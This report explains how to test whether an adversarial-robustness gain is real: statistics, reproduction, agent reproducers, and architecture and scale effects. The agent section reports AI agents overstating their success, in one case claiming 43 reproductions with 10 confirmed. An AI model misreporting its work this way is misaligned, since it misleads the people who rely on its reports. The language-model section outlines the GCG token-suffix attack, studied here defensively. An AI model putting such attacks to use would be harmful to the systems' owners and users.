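With many runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2 standard errors to either side of the mean. With only five runs per arm, the multiplier is about 2.3. It comes from the t distribution, which allows for the variances being rough estimates. The interval is therefore 1.5 ± 0.65, or roughly 0.9 to 2.2 points. The gain is probably real, and probably smaller than the first pair of runs suggested.

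The conclusion weakens quickly with fewer runs. With the same variances and three runs per arm, the multiplier rises to 2.8 and the interval becomes 1.5 ± 1.0. With two runs per arm, the multiplier is 4.3 and the interval is 1.5 ± 1.9, which includes zero.

If both arms used the same five seeds by design, the team can work with the column of differences instead. The differences have a variance of 0.15, so the standard error of their mean is √(0.15/5) ≈ 0.17. The multiplier is now 2.8, which gives an interval of 1.5 ± 0.48. Pairing helps only when a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other.

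All of these runs share the same 10,000 test images, which are also a sample. In the original pair of runs, the 200-image difference might consist of 600 images that only the defended network got right and 400 that only the baseline did. The standard error from the choice of images would then be √(600 + 400 − 200²/10,000) ≈ 32 images, or 0.32 points. Running more seeds does not reduce this error. Neither calculation covers the variation between settings, which can only be estimated with data from several settings.

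Picking the best of several versions can make ordinary noise look like a gain. Suppose a team tries ten versions of its defence, none of which has any effect, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.45 points. On average, the best of the ten will beat a single baseline run by about 0.7 points. If the team chose that version by its test score, the same score can't serve as evidence that the version works. Rerunning the chosen version with new seeds, without any further selection, removes most of the bias.

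Choosing when to stop training is another form of selection, and TRADES and Rice and colleagues' comparison with it both report results from the point in training with the best test score. When Rice and colleagues instead chose the point using 1,000 images held out from the training set, the robust error was only slightly higher, at 46.9% compared with 46.7% for the point that was best on the test set.

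### A checklist for the original setting

The order runs roughly from cheap to expensive, so that a false gain fails early. Rerunning another group's code raises problems of its own.

1. Attack the saved weights of both networks with AutoAttack, at the original budget and a few others. Confirm that robust accuracy falls to zero when the budget is very large.
2. Design an attack for this particular defence, or ask someone outside the team to do it. Run it on the baseline too.
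3. Compare the two training configurations line by line, including weight decay, batch size, learning rate and length of training. Retrain the baseline if any line differs for a reason unrelated to the method.
4. Tune both methods with the same number of trials, and choose settings and stopping points on held-out training images.
5. Fix every choice, train each method with about five new seeds, and score the networks on the test set once. Report the mean gain with its confidence interval, and list the individual runs.

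## Reproducing the result independently

The team that invented the defence can work through that whole checklist alone and still miss its own mistakes. If its evaluation script has a bug, the same bug will affect the runs with all five new seeds. A reproduction obtains the reported result again in the original setting. The less it shares with the first attempt, the more kinds of error it can expose.

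### The ladder of checks

*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete, 2021) classifies repeat experiments by which parts of the original they change. These parts are the artifacts (code, data and other digital materials), the random factors, such as seeds, and the fixed factors that the experimenter picks, such as the dataset. For a robustness gain, this classification leads to four successive checks.

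| Check | Who runs it | Code | Setting | Main threat it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Original team | Original | Original | The number came from one lucky run, or the team cannot regenerate it |
| Outside rerun | Other people | Original | Original | The number depends on the team's own machines, files or unrecorded choices |
| Reimplementation | Other people | Their own | Original | A bug or an undescribed ingredient in the original code produced the gain |
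| New-setting test | Anyone | Either | New | The gain is specific to the original architecture, dataset or evaluator |

An independent rerun is done by people with no stake in the result. López-Ibáñez and colleagues point out that researchers look for errors when their new method does badly and much less when it does well. Researchers may do the opposite with the methods they compare it to. Errors that inflate a gain are therefore the most likely to reach publication.

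Rerunning a team's code repeats any errors in it. Suppose the team's script passes the number of attack steps only to the baseline's evaluation, so the defended network is attacked with the default ten steps instead of twenty. Anyone who runs the script will get 52.0% again. A group that writes its own evaluation from the paper will attack both networks with twenty steps and may see the gain shrink. Reimplementation also tests whether the method, as the paper describes it, is enough to produce the gain. Of the four checks, it contributes the most to internal validity.

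Reruns, outside reruns and reimplementations do not test external validity, because they all measure g(a, d, e) at the same a, d and e. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* that being able to repeat a computation may be necessary for reaching the same scientific conclusion again, but is not sufficient.

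Reproducing the original result is worthwhile before testing in a new setting. If a group writes its own code, goes straight to a ResNet-50 and finds no gain, the cause could be the new architecture or the new code. López-Ibáñez and colleagues recommend repeating the original experiment with the new code first, so that only the architecture remains as an explanation.

Authors use different names for these checks. The Association for Computing Machinery calls an outside rerun "reproducibility" and a reimplementation "replicability", but it used the two words the other way round until August 2020. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, still use "replication" for running the authors' code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), who study AI agents in social science, use "replicability" only for tests on new data. Because usage varies, readers need to check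 what the experimenters changed.

### What a reproducer needs

The quickest check is to attack both networks again, which requires only their weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends releasing the source code and the exact model evaluated, ideally with a one-line script that runs the whole defence. Weights are enough to test a claim about one trained model, but testing a claim about the training method also requires the training code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, note that weights alone reveal hardly anything about the data and training scheme behind them.

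A reproducer has to know which training images the team held out for choosing the stopping point, and whether it attacked all 10,000 test images or a subset. Hicsonmez and colleagues say they have seen authors leave difficult samples out of a test. The full attack settings, including the library and the number of restarts, matter as much. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives an example of a testable claim, which states the accuracy, the limit on the alteration and the attacker's access to the network. When that paper appeared in 2018, only four of the defences it studied had complete public code.

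Recorded seeds help to trace a discrepancy but don't guarantee identical weights. Raff and Farris cite evidence that popular software libraries can produce 10% variations in results even on the same hardware. A reproducer should therefore compare averages over several seeds instead of expecting identical results, and should know the hardware and library versions in case the averages don't match.

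Some authors cannot release code, for legal or commercial reasons. For them, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a weaker check in which reviewers inspect training logs and recompute the scores from saved outputs. Five experienced reviewers needed about 5 minutes for a short scoring script and 45 minutes to an hour for a long one. For robust accuracy, reviewers could use saved predictions to confirm that the team counted correctly, but not that its attack was strong.

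### Why reproductions fail

The materials needed to reproduce a result are often missing. *Zero-Interaction Security* (2019) describes an attempt to reproduce five published security schemes, none of which had public code or data. When asked by email, one team sent its code without data and another sent its data. Even with that data and the same software package, the results did not match, probably because different versions of the package had different default settings.

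In other cases the code exists but does something different from what the paper describes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with their code. Code was available for 87 of them, and the agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper. It found code that produced every result it traced for only 8% of the papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and a further 8.3% trivial, so most of the discrepancies are probably real. Many may not affect the headline result, though, since the agent rated only 388 of the 609 as high or medium severity.

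Authors can also leave a performance trick out of both the paper and the code. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that averaging predictions over altered copies of a test image, or combining several networks, sometimes raises a score but is barely mentioned in the text. If a robustness paper used such a trick only on the defended network and didn't report it, others could not reproduce the gain.

A reproduction sometimes fails because the reproducer made a mistake. During a large reproduction effort in 2026, the organisers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) cites this case as a warning to auditors. A failed reproduction shows that two attempts disagree, and finding out which one is wrong takes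 further work.

### How often reproductions succeed

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85%.

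Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones correlated with successful reproduction. Readability, measured by how many readings it took to produce an implementation, had the strongest correlation. Replies from the authors and fully specified settings also correlated with success. Year of publication (p = 0.964) and availability of code (p = 0.213) had no detectable relationship with it. These correlations come from papers chosen by one researcher. A paper that is hard to implement probably also gets more readings, which would explain part of the link with readability. The sample ends in 2017, the year of the PGD paper, so it is weak evidence about the success rate for modern defences.

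Some of Raff's criteria would be too loose for a typical robustness gain. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the reported ones. If a paper reports 50.0% for the baseline and 52.0% for the defence, a reproduction that gets 50.0% for both would pass, although the gain has vanished. Comparing the gains is better. Suppose the original team measured a gain of 1.5 points and an outside group measures 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.28. The difference of 0.6 has a standard error of √(0.28² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.40 points, so the results are compatible. Their average, 1.2 points, is a better estimate than either alone.

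Success rates are lower in a study that used the authors' own materials. In *"Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility"* (2023), Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years on 744 machine learning papers from four leading security conferences, from 2013 to 2022. According to the summary in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026), only 298 of the papers came with artifacts. Olszewski and colleagues ran 46% of these, and 20% of the repositories they tested produced the results in the paper. That is at most about 60 papers, or 8% of the 744.

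Raff's 63.5% and the 20% from the security conferences measure different things. Raff could write his own code to get past any obstacle and needed to confirm only most of a paper's claims, whereas Olszewski and colleagues depended on whatever the original authors had released. Code in an old repository can fail to run because a library has changed, even if the result was right.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) has encouraged such work since 2018. Its NeurIPS 2019 round received 173 submissions, and the conference accepted 1,427 papers that year. The 2026 round is an official track of NeurIPS and has 16 accepted papers. One revisits a defence that protects photographs of faces against malicious AI editing. Another revisits adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that links images with text, as a way to make the model easier to interpret. Neither directly tests a gain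 in robust accuracy. The challenge also doesn't give a general rate of successful reproduction, because participants choose which papers to test and reviewers choose which reports to accept.

### The dispute over released code

Raff and Farris argue that the emphasis on releasing code may harm science in the long run. When a paper comes without code, anyone who wants to use its method has to reimplement it. People then abandon methods that do not work, and authors come under pressure to correct poor descriptions. Public code removes this pressure, because people can use a method without understanding it, and reviewers can confirm that a program runs without checking that it does what the paper describes.

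Their main example is word2vec, a widely used method for representing words as vectors. Researchers worked from the released code or direct translations of it, and six years passed before anyone publicly documented that the code doesn't follow the steps described in the paper. López-Ibáñez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bug in one implementation of an algorithm spread to many software packages because nobody had written an independent version. The bug may have affected hundreds of published papers.

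Robustness researchers can reasonably reply that even a careful evaluation can contain subtle errors, and that releasing code and trained models is one of the most useful ways to get them corrected (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). For example, AutoAttack exposed large overestimates of robustness, and Croce and Hein could test dozens of defences with it because the trained networks were available. If they had needed to retrain each network from its description, the defences' inventors could have blamed every low score on the retraining. The word2vec example also partly supports releasing code, since nobody could have found the mismatch without seeing it.

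Raff's study doesn't show whether having the code helps people reproduce a paper. It found that code made no detectable difference, but it excluded any paper whose code Raff had seen before managing to reproduce it, so it tests only whether papers with public code are easier to reproduce from their text. Raff and Farris oppose only compulsory code release, and they admit they have no comparable evidence that withholding code would improve anything.

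The case for release seems stronger for robustness, because many false gains come from a weak attack, which outsiders can replace if they have the network. The objection still applies to anyone who treats a successful outside rerun as proof. A reproducer can get both benefits by first writing an implementation from the paper, then opening the released code to explain any differences. This requires public code, and Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five large conferences they studied.

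### AI agents as reproducers

Reimplementing a paper takes a skilled person's time, and AI agents are starting to take over some of the work. In PaperBench, an early test, agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent of early 2025 scored 21%, and that on a comparable subset the best agent score was 27%, compared with 41% for human researchers.

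Several larger tests followed in 2026. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from 12 research areas. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 19-day public challenge in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to try to reproduce ICML papers.

| Test | What the agents received | What counted as success | Result |
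|---|---|---|---|
| Salunkhe and colleagues | The paper, whatever its authors had released, and one target result | The target value within a set tolerance, from an experiment the agent ran itself | Best agent: 41% of papers with code, data and weights; 27% without weights; 15% without code |
| Wu and colleagues | 93 tasks built on published scientific claims | Independently verifiable evidence for the claims | Best agent: 14% of tasks in full, with a partial score of 59% |
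| Abid | The paper, plus code where it existed | An automated judge's verdict on each claim | 51% of 2,226 papers had at least one verified claim; 12% reproduced in full |

The rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent turn each claim of a paper into a target with recorded evidence. The agent matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers, according to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the work. But repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets and varied in how closely they matched its numbers. Fixing the target before the agent starts, as Salunkhe and colleagues did, prevents this.

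The choice of agent matters too. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four cheaper models and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so their figures probably understate what the best systems can do. Specialised training can matter as well as general ability. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model specifically for replication, and it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not trained on.

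An agent's own report is poor evidence that it reproduced a result. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, agents claimed success in 128 of 400 runs, while a separate language model that inspected logs and outputs confirmed success in 73. One agent claimed 43 reproductions, of which 10 were confirmed. Another underreported, claiming 19 when 27 were confirmed. The most common procedural error, which occurred in 63 runs, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

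Cost is now less of an obstacle, at an average of $12 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction. But agents did badly on papers that needed a lot of computing. In the group that needed the most, they succeeded in one of 48 runs and used only 6% of the computing time available. Adversarial training is slow, so an agent may be more useful for attacking released weights again than for retraining a defence from scratch.

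When an agent fails to reproduce a result, a person still has to interpret the failure. Dong and colleagues had an agent check 133 tables and figures in 36 conference papers, after the authors had stated what their code could reproduce and under what conditions. The check failed for 85 results, but 68 of those failures required nothing from the authors. Private data or a very long experiment, for instance, can prevent a full reproduction without implying a mistake. Three of the 48 successful checks also called for a clarification or repair. After human review, 20 issues went to the authors, and all were eventually closed, though some results were still not fully reproduced.

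Agents in the ICML challenge found a flawed theorem about robustness, so they can find serious errors in this field. However, different teams reached conflicting verdicts on 242 papers. The organisers' guide, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, let agents replace a closed model with a similar open one, provided the model was not the paper's own contribution, and did not class this as a reduced test. This rule would be a problem for a robustness gain, because the network is part of the setting. If the gain disappeared after such a substitution, nobody could tell whether the original result was wrong or the defence did not suit the new network.

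## Repeating the test on other architectures and training recipes

Suppose a robustness gain on a ResNet-18 holds up under stronger attacks, equal tuning and an outside reimplementation, but disappears on a vision transformer. The likely causes are the new architecture and the training recipe that came with it. These are hard to separate because a transformer rarely trains well with settings chosen for a ResNet.

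### Why a method can depend on the network

Adversarial training requires more capacity than ordinary training because the network has to fit slightly altered versions of each image as well as the image itself. A small network may not have enough capacity, while a large one may overfit its training images. A defence that works by constraining the network could therefore help the large one but harm the small one.

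Normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, can also matter. Batch normalisation uses averages over the whole batch of images during training, so mixing clean and attacked images in one batch changes those averages. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, uses only each image's own values, so mixing has no such effect.

The activation function determines how each unit responds to its input, and it shapes the gradients that the training attack follows. ReLU, the usual choice in older networks, sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU is smooth. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) measured the effect of replacing ReLU with GELU on ImageNet while turning a ResNet-50 step by step into a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows several features from transformers. GELU raised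 robust accuracy from 28.1% to 29.6% in the standard ResNet-50, and from 27.4% to 33.4% in a ResNet-50 with a patch stem, a first layer that cuts the image into separate squares.

The patch stem alone lowered the score by 0.7 points and GELU alone raised it by 1.5, but together they raised it by 5.3. GELU therefore added 6.0 points on the network with the patch stem, and a team that tried it only on the standard network would have missed most of that benefit. The scores come from 1,000 images, so GELU's gain on the standard network amounts to 15 images and could be chance. Its gain with the patch stem amounts to 60 images, which is less likely to be chance.

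Inventors also tune a method on the network they develop it with, and the best settings may differ elsewhere, as they did for DALE's margin on a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. (Recipes can change the performance of OOD detectors too.)

### A controlled test of the first layer

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested one small architectural change on three networks. They replaced the patch stem with a convolutional stem (a short series of small overlapping filters that shrink the image gradually), which hardly changes the number of parameters. The networks were a ConvNeXt-T, a ViT-S (a small vision transformer) and an isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which splits the image into patches like a transformer but processes them with convolutions.

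All the networks were trained against attacks that could change any pixel value by at most 4/255, which is an ℓ∞ limit. Singh and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on 5,000 images under that limit and under two others not used in training. The ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ1 limit caps the sum of absolute changes. An ℓ1 attack can therefore change a few pixels a lot.

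With a basic recipe, the convolutional stem raised the ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy only from 37.1% to 37.6%, but it raised ℓ2 accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% and ℓ1 accuracy from 8.8% to 18.6%. The other two networks also gained more in ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy, which they had not been trained for, than in ℓ∞ accuracy. Testing only ℓ∞ accuracy on the ConvNeXt-T would have missed most of the stem's benefit.

Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison as they improved the training recipe. They started from weights already trained to classify clean images, then added heavy augmentation (strong random distortions and blends of training images), then trained for 300 passes instead of 50. The table gives the percentage-point gain from the convolutional stem at each stage, calculated from their results.

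| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | Isotropic, ℓ∞ | Isotropic, ℓ2 | ViT-S, ℓ∞ | ViT-S, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +0.5 | +11.3 | +1.8 | +19.2 | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| With clean pre-training | +0.6 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +7.9 | +5.2 | +12.6 |
| With heavy augmentation as well | +1.0 | +9.7 | +3.6 | +10.7 | +4.8 | +9.8 |
| With 300 passes as well | +0.9 | +10.4 | +1.7 | +12.6 | +4.1 | +12.9 |

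The convolutional stem did not reduce robustness in any comparison in the table, which is good evidence for it on networks of this size. But its 11-point ℓ2 gain on the ConvNeXt disappeared with pre-training and returned with heavy augmentation, which lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 points with the patch stem and raised it by 5.4 points with the convolutional stem.

Only the basic row is a fair comparison. No pre-trained weights existed for the networks with a convolutional stem, so Singh and colleagues took the patch-stem weights, initialised the new stem randomly and trained on clean images for another 100 passes. The convolutional-stem networks in the lower rows therefore had more training on clean images, which might account for part of the difference.

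The gain from heavy augmentation depends on the network. With patch stems, heavy augmentation raised ℓ∞ accuracy by 4.9 points on the ConvNeXt-T and 0.1 on the ViT-S, but lowered it by 0.4 on the isotropic network. Without pre-training, a ConvNeXt failed to train with the augmentation at all, so a team that had tried it only from random weights would have rejected it.

The stem results also seem to conflict with those of Croce and Hein, whose patch stem raised a ResNet-50's ℓ2 accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4%. This is probably because the convolutional stems in the two studies differed. A standard ResNet-50 begins with a single large filter followed by pooling, while Singh and colleagues used two or four small filters with normalisation and GELU after each. Both are convolutional, so a claim about stems has to specify the layers.

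### Rankings that change with the attack

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used the same training recipe for every network within each dataset. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of six of the architectures on CIFAR-10.

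| Network | Type | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Convolutional | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 |
| WideResNet | Convolutional | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 |
| VGG | Convolutional | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 |
| ViT | Transformer | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 |
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 |
| CvT | Transformer with convolutions | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 |

The ResNet beats PVTv2 by 7 points under the limit used in training and loses to it by 18 and 30 points under the other two. Liu and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks overfit to the kind of attack they train on, and they saw a similar pattern when they trained with TRADES. Not every architecture fits this pattern, though. VGG, an old and simple convolutional design, held up better than several transformers under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and CvT did worst of all 20 architectures.

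*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 existing architectures on the full ImageNet under matched training settings. At comparable sizes, transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial attacks, but less robust to natural noise and to differences in how software decodes and resizes images. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit, transformers took the top places, whereas convolutional networks had led on CIFAR-10. The study treated adversarial training as a separate factor, so the reversal could come from the training as well as from the dataset.

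Singh and colleagues also found that no architecture family was reliably the most robust. Their ConvNeXts did best under ℓ∞ attacks, while their transformers did best under attacks not seen in training. A defence therefore needs testing on several architectures, not just the "best" one.

### How much the architecture alone can matter

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) evaluates every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image classifiers for research on automatic architecture search. The networks share one skeleton, which repeats a small building block called a cell. A cell has six connections, and each carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a plain copy, or nothing. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct networks. All of them had the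 same training recipe.

The closest comparison is among the 408 networks whose cells have exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, because they have equal numbers of parameters and differ only in cell layout. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the attacks, still ranged from about 20% to 41%. In most of the 20 best, one convolution directly follows the other.

This spread is about ten times the team's gain. If a paper tests its defence on one network and takes the baseline's score from a paper that used another, the change of architecture could easily account for the whole difference in scores. Tang and colleagues similarly warn that slight differences in architecture or training may override the gains from defences.

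However, the spread in robustness across architectures doesn't show that gains vary, because each gain is a difference between two results on the same architecture, and that architecture's own robustness cancels out. The NAS-Bench-201 networks were also trained in the ordinary way, and adversarial training might narrow or widen the range.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested the gain more directly by comparing TRADES with plain adversarial training on six small datasets, using 40 pre-trained networks of 5 to 90 million parameters. It tuned each combination of network, training method and dataset separately. TRADES did better overall, most clearly on convolutional networks and on hybrids that mix convolution with attention (the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different patches). The two methods were about equal on purely attention-based networks.

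The advantage of TRADES over its baseline depends on the architecture family, even after separate tuning. The comparison used a score based on rankings across datasets and kinds of damage, so it doesn't translate directly into points of robust accuracy. Each configuration also had the same computing budget, so slower networks got fewer tuning trials.

The length of fine-tuning also changed the results. Adversarially pre-trained networks took the top three places after five passes, but the best of them came ninth after 50. A paper that used only the short schedule would have reported a benefit that disappears with longer training.

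### Testing the explanation as well as the gain

A method's inventors can go further and test why it works. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), for example, starts from robust overfitting. After 200 passes through the training data, a ResNet-18 variant had a robust accuracy of 84% on its CIFAR-10 training images but 43% on the test images. The paper proposes that this gap should be smaller when the loss is flatter around the final weights, meaning that it rises less when the weights change slightly.

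Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) encourages flatness directly. Each training step works like this:

1. Attack a batch of images with PGD.
2. Find a small change v to the weights that raises the loss on the whole attacked batch.
3. Compute the gradient at the changed weights w + v, update the weights with it, and subtract v again.

The change to each layer l satisfies ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖, so its size is at most a fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. A relative limit suits a method meant for many networks. With ReLU, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but a fixed limit would allow different relative changes in the two versions.

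AWP's inventors first tested the explanation without using AWP. On the ResNet-18 variant, the loss landscape stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked, then became sharper as the gap widened. They saw the same trend with a VGG-19 and a WideResNet, on two more datasets, under an ℓ2 limit and with other learning-rate schedules. When they then raised γ, the loss landscape became flatter and the gap smaller, whereas random changes to the weights did not improve test robustness. This control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the weights would help.

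AWP improved robustness in almost every test, but by uneven amounts. On the ResNet-18 variant, it raised the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 gain was larger at the end of training, at 10.3 points, because the baseline had overfitted. On a WideResNet under AutoAttack, AWP added 3.1 points to TRADES but only 0.5 to a recipe with extra unlabelled images. With that recipe, AWP lowered robust accuracy under FGSM by 1.7 points.

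This kind of explanation helps predict where a gain will shrink. If AWP works by reducing overfitting, it should help less when more data has already reduced it, and the 0.5 points fit that prediction. A team could measure the gap between training and test robustness on a new network before deciding whether to try AWP on it.

The VGG-19 test examined the link between flatness and the gap, not whether robust accuracy improved. All three networks are convolutional and all the images are small, so the experiments don't establish that AWP helps a transformer on ImageNet. Flatness alone also doesn't ensure the best robustness. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss of all the methods compared, but not the highest test robustness, because it had learned less from the training images.

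### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

A robustness gain also needs to be tested at different network sizes, even within one architecture family. Singh and colleagues also trained larger networks with the same 50-pass recipe, so the convolutional stem's gain can be compared across sizes.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Gain, ℓ∞ | Gain, ℓ2 | Gain, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | +1.0 | +9.7 | +9.7 |
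| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | +0.1 | +7.0 | +6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| ViT-S | 22 | +4.8 | +9.8 | +9.7 |
| ViT-M | 39 | +1.6 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-B | 87 | +2.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |

The large gains under unseen limits mostly disappear by about 90 million parameters, and the ℓ1 gain turns negative on the two larger transformers. The extra layer in the ConvNeXt-B's stem may also contribute to this decline. Someone who tested only the smallest networks would have expected a gain of about 10 points on the largest. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training instead grew with size.

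Researchers often test small models because they can't afford to train the large one they care about. König and colleagues call these stand-ins proxy models and argue that experiments on them cannot, by themselves, show that a finding holds at scale. Suppose a defence gains 2.0 points at 10 million parameters, 1.5 at 30 million and 1.0 at 90 million. If the gain falls by another half point with each further tripling, it reaches zero at 810 million, but it might also level off at 1.0. The three measurements fit both possibilities equally well, and repeating them with more seeds wouldn't help, so researchers would have to test a larger model.

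A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to results at several sizes and use to predict the result at a larger one. König and colleagues point out that to call a formula a scaling law is to claim external validity. Such laws have worked best for predicting the loss in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In one case, researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing. But König and colleagues also cite laws that held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, and conclusions about data selection that reversed when other training settings changed.

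A small model can't stand in for a larger one if it lacks the behaviour being tested. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested how well 21 language models could learn a task from examples in their prompt while an adversary altered the prompt. Models with a clean accuracy below 70% had almost no robustness to measure. A defence tested on one of these models would probably show no gain, even if it would help a more capable model.

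*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted the success rate of several attacks and image corruptions on public vision models as 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters), so the predicted rate falls by about 13 points when a model is ten times larger. The models also differ in their training, which may explain some of the trend. The formula predicts the same rate for a defended network and a baseline of the same size, so it can't be used to estimate the gain from the defence.

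A scaling law is most useful when the team fits it to the robustness gain, keeps the training recipe fixed and leaves the largest model it can train out of the fit. If the law fitted to the smaller models correctly predicts the largest model's gain, a modest extrapolation to even larger models is more reasonable.

### Evidence from language models

Language models come in families with many sizes, so robustness can be tested across a wider range of scales. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models from two families into text classifiers, for example to recognise spam. The Pythia models had from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models started at half a billion. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text, using gradients to search for tokens that change the model's answer.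 The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassifies after the attack.

Adversarial training worked at every size and in both families. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute. Large and small models benefited about proportionally, so a large model that started more robust kept its lead but didn't extend it. This is the most direct evidence here that the gain from a defence can carry over to other sizes.

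The gain carried over less well when the attack also changed. When Howe and colleagues inserted the attack 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large Pythia models kept most of their new robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the attack came at the beginning. When the models were instead trained against a much weaker attack made of random tokens, small models gained more protection against GCG than large ones did. Results from a small model can therefore underestimate or overestimate what a large one would gain, depending on whether the test attack or the training attack changes.

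Most other recent studies ask whether larger models are more robust to begin with, and their answers vary:

- In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), attacks succeeded less often on larger BERT and RoBERTa models but more often on larger GPT-2 models.
- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined reward models, which score the quality of a text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The middle one was generally the most robust.
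- *FLUKE* (2025) altered mathematics problems for Llama-3.1 models. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the failure measure fell from 10% to 2% for spelling changes but only from 22% to 17% for negation. At 405 billion, the figures were 2% and 18%.

Whether a robustness gain appears to hold across models can also depend on how robustness is measured. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. GCG attacks needed 20 times as much computing to break the largest model as the smallest, but they succeeded about equally often at all three sizes. A defence could likewise increase the computing an attack needs without lowering its success rate.

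Researchers can check a result on other model families by repeating only part of a study. *Brittlebench* (2026) measured how changes in the wording of a prompt affect Llama and Qwen models, then rechecked the main trends on Gemma, Mistral and Phi with 12 changes and three benchmarks. Most of the trends held, but their size varied. Padding the prompt especially harmed Mistral's and Gemma's performance. Another group of changes, labelled prompt augmentation, moderately reduced Mistral's performance, hardly affected Phi's and slightly improved Gemma's.

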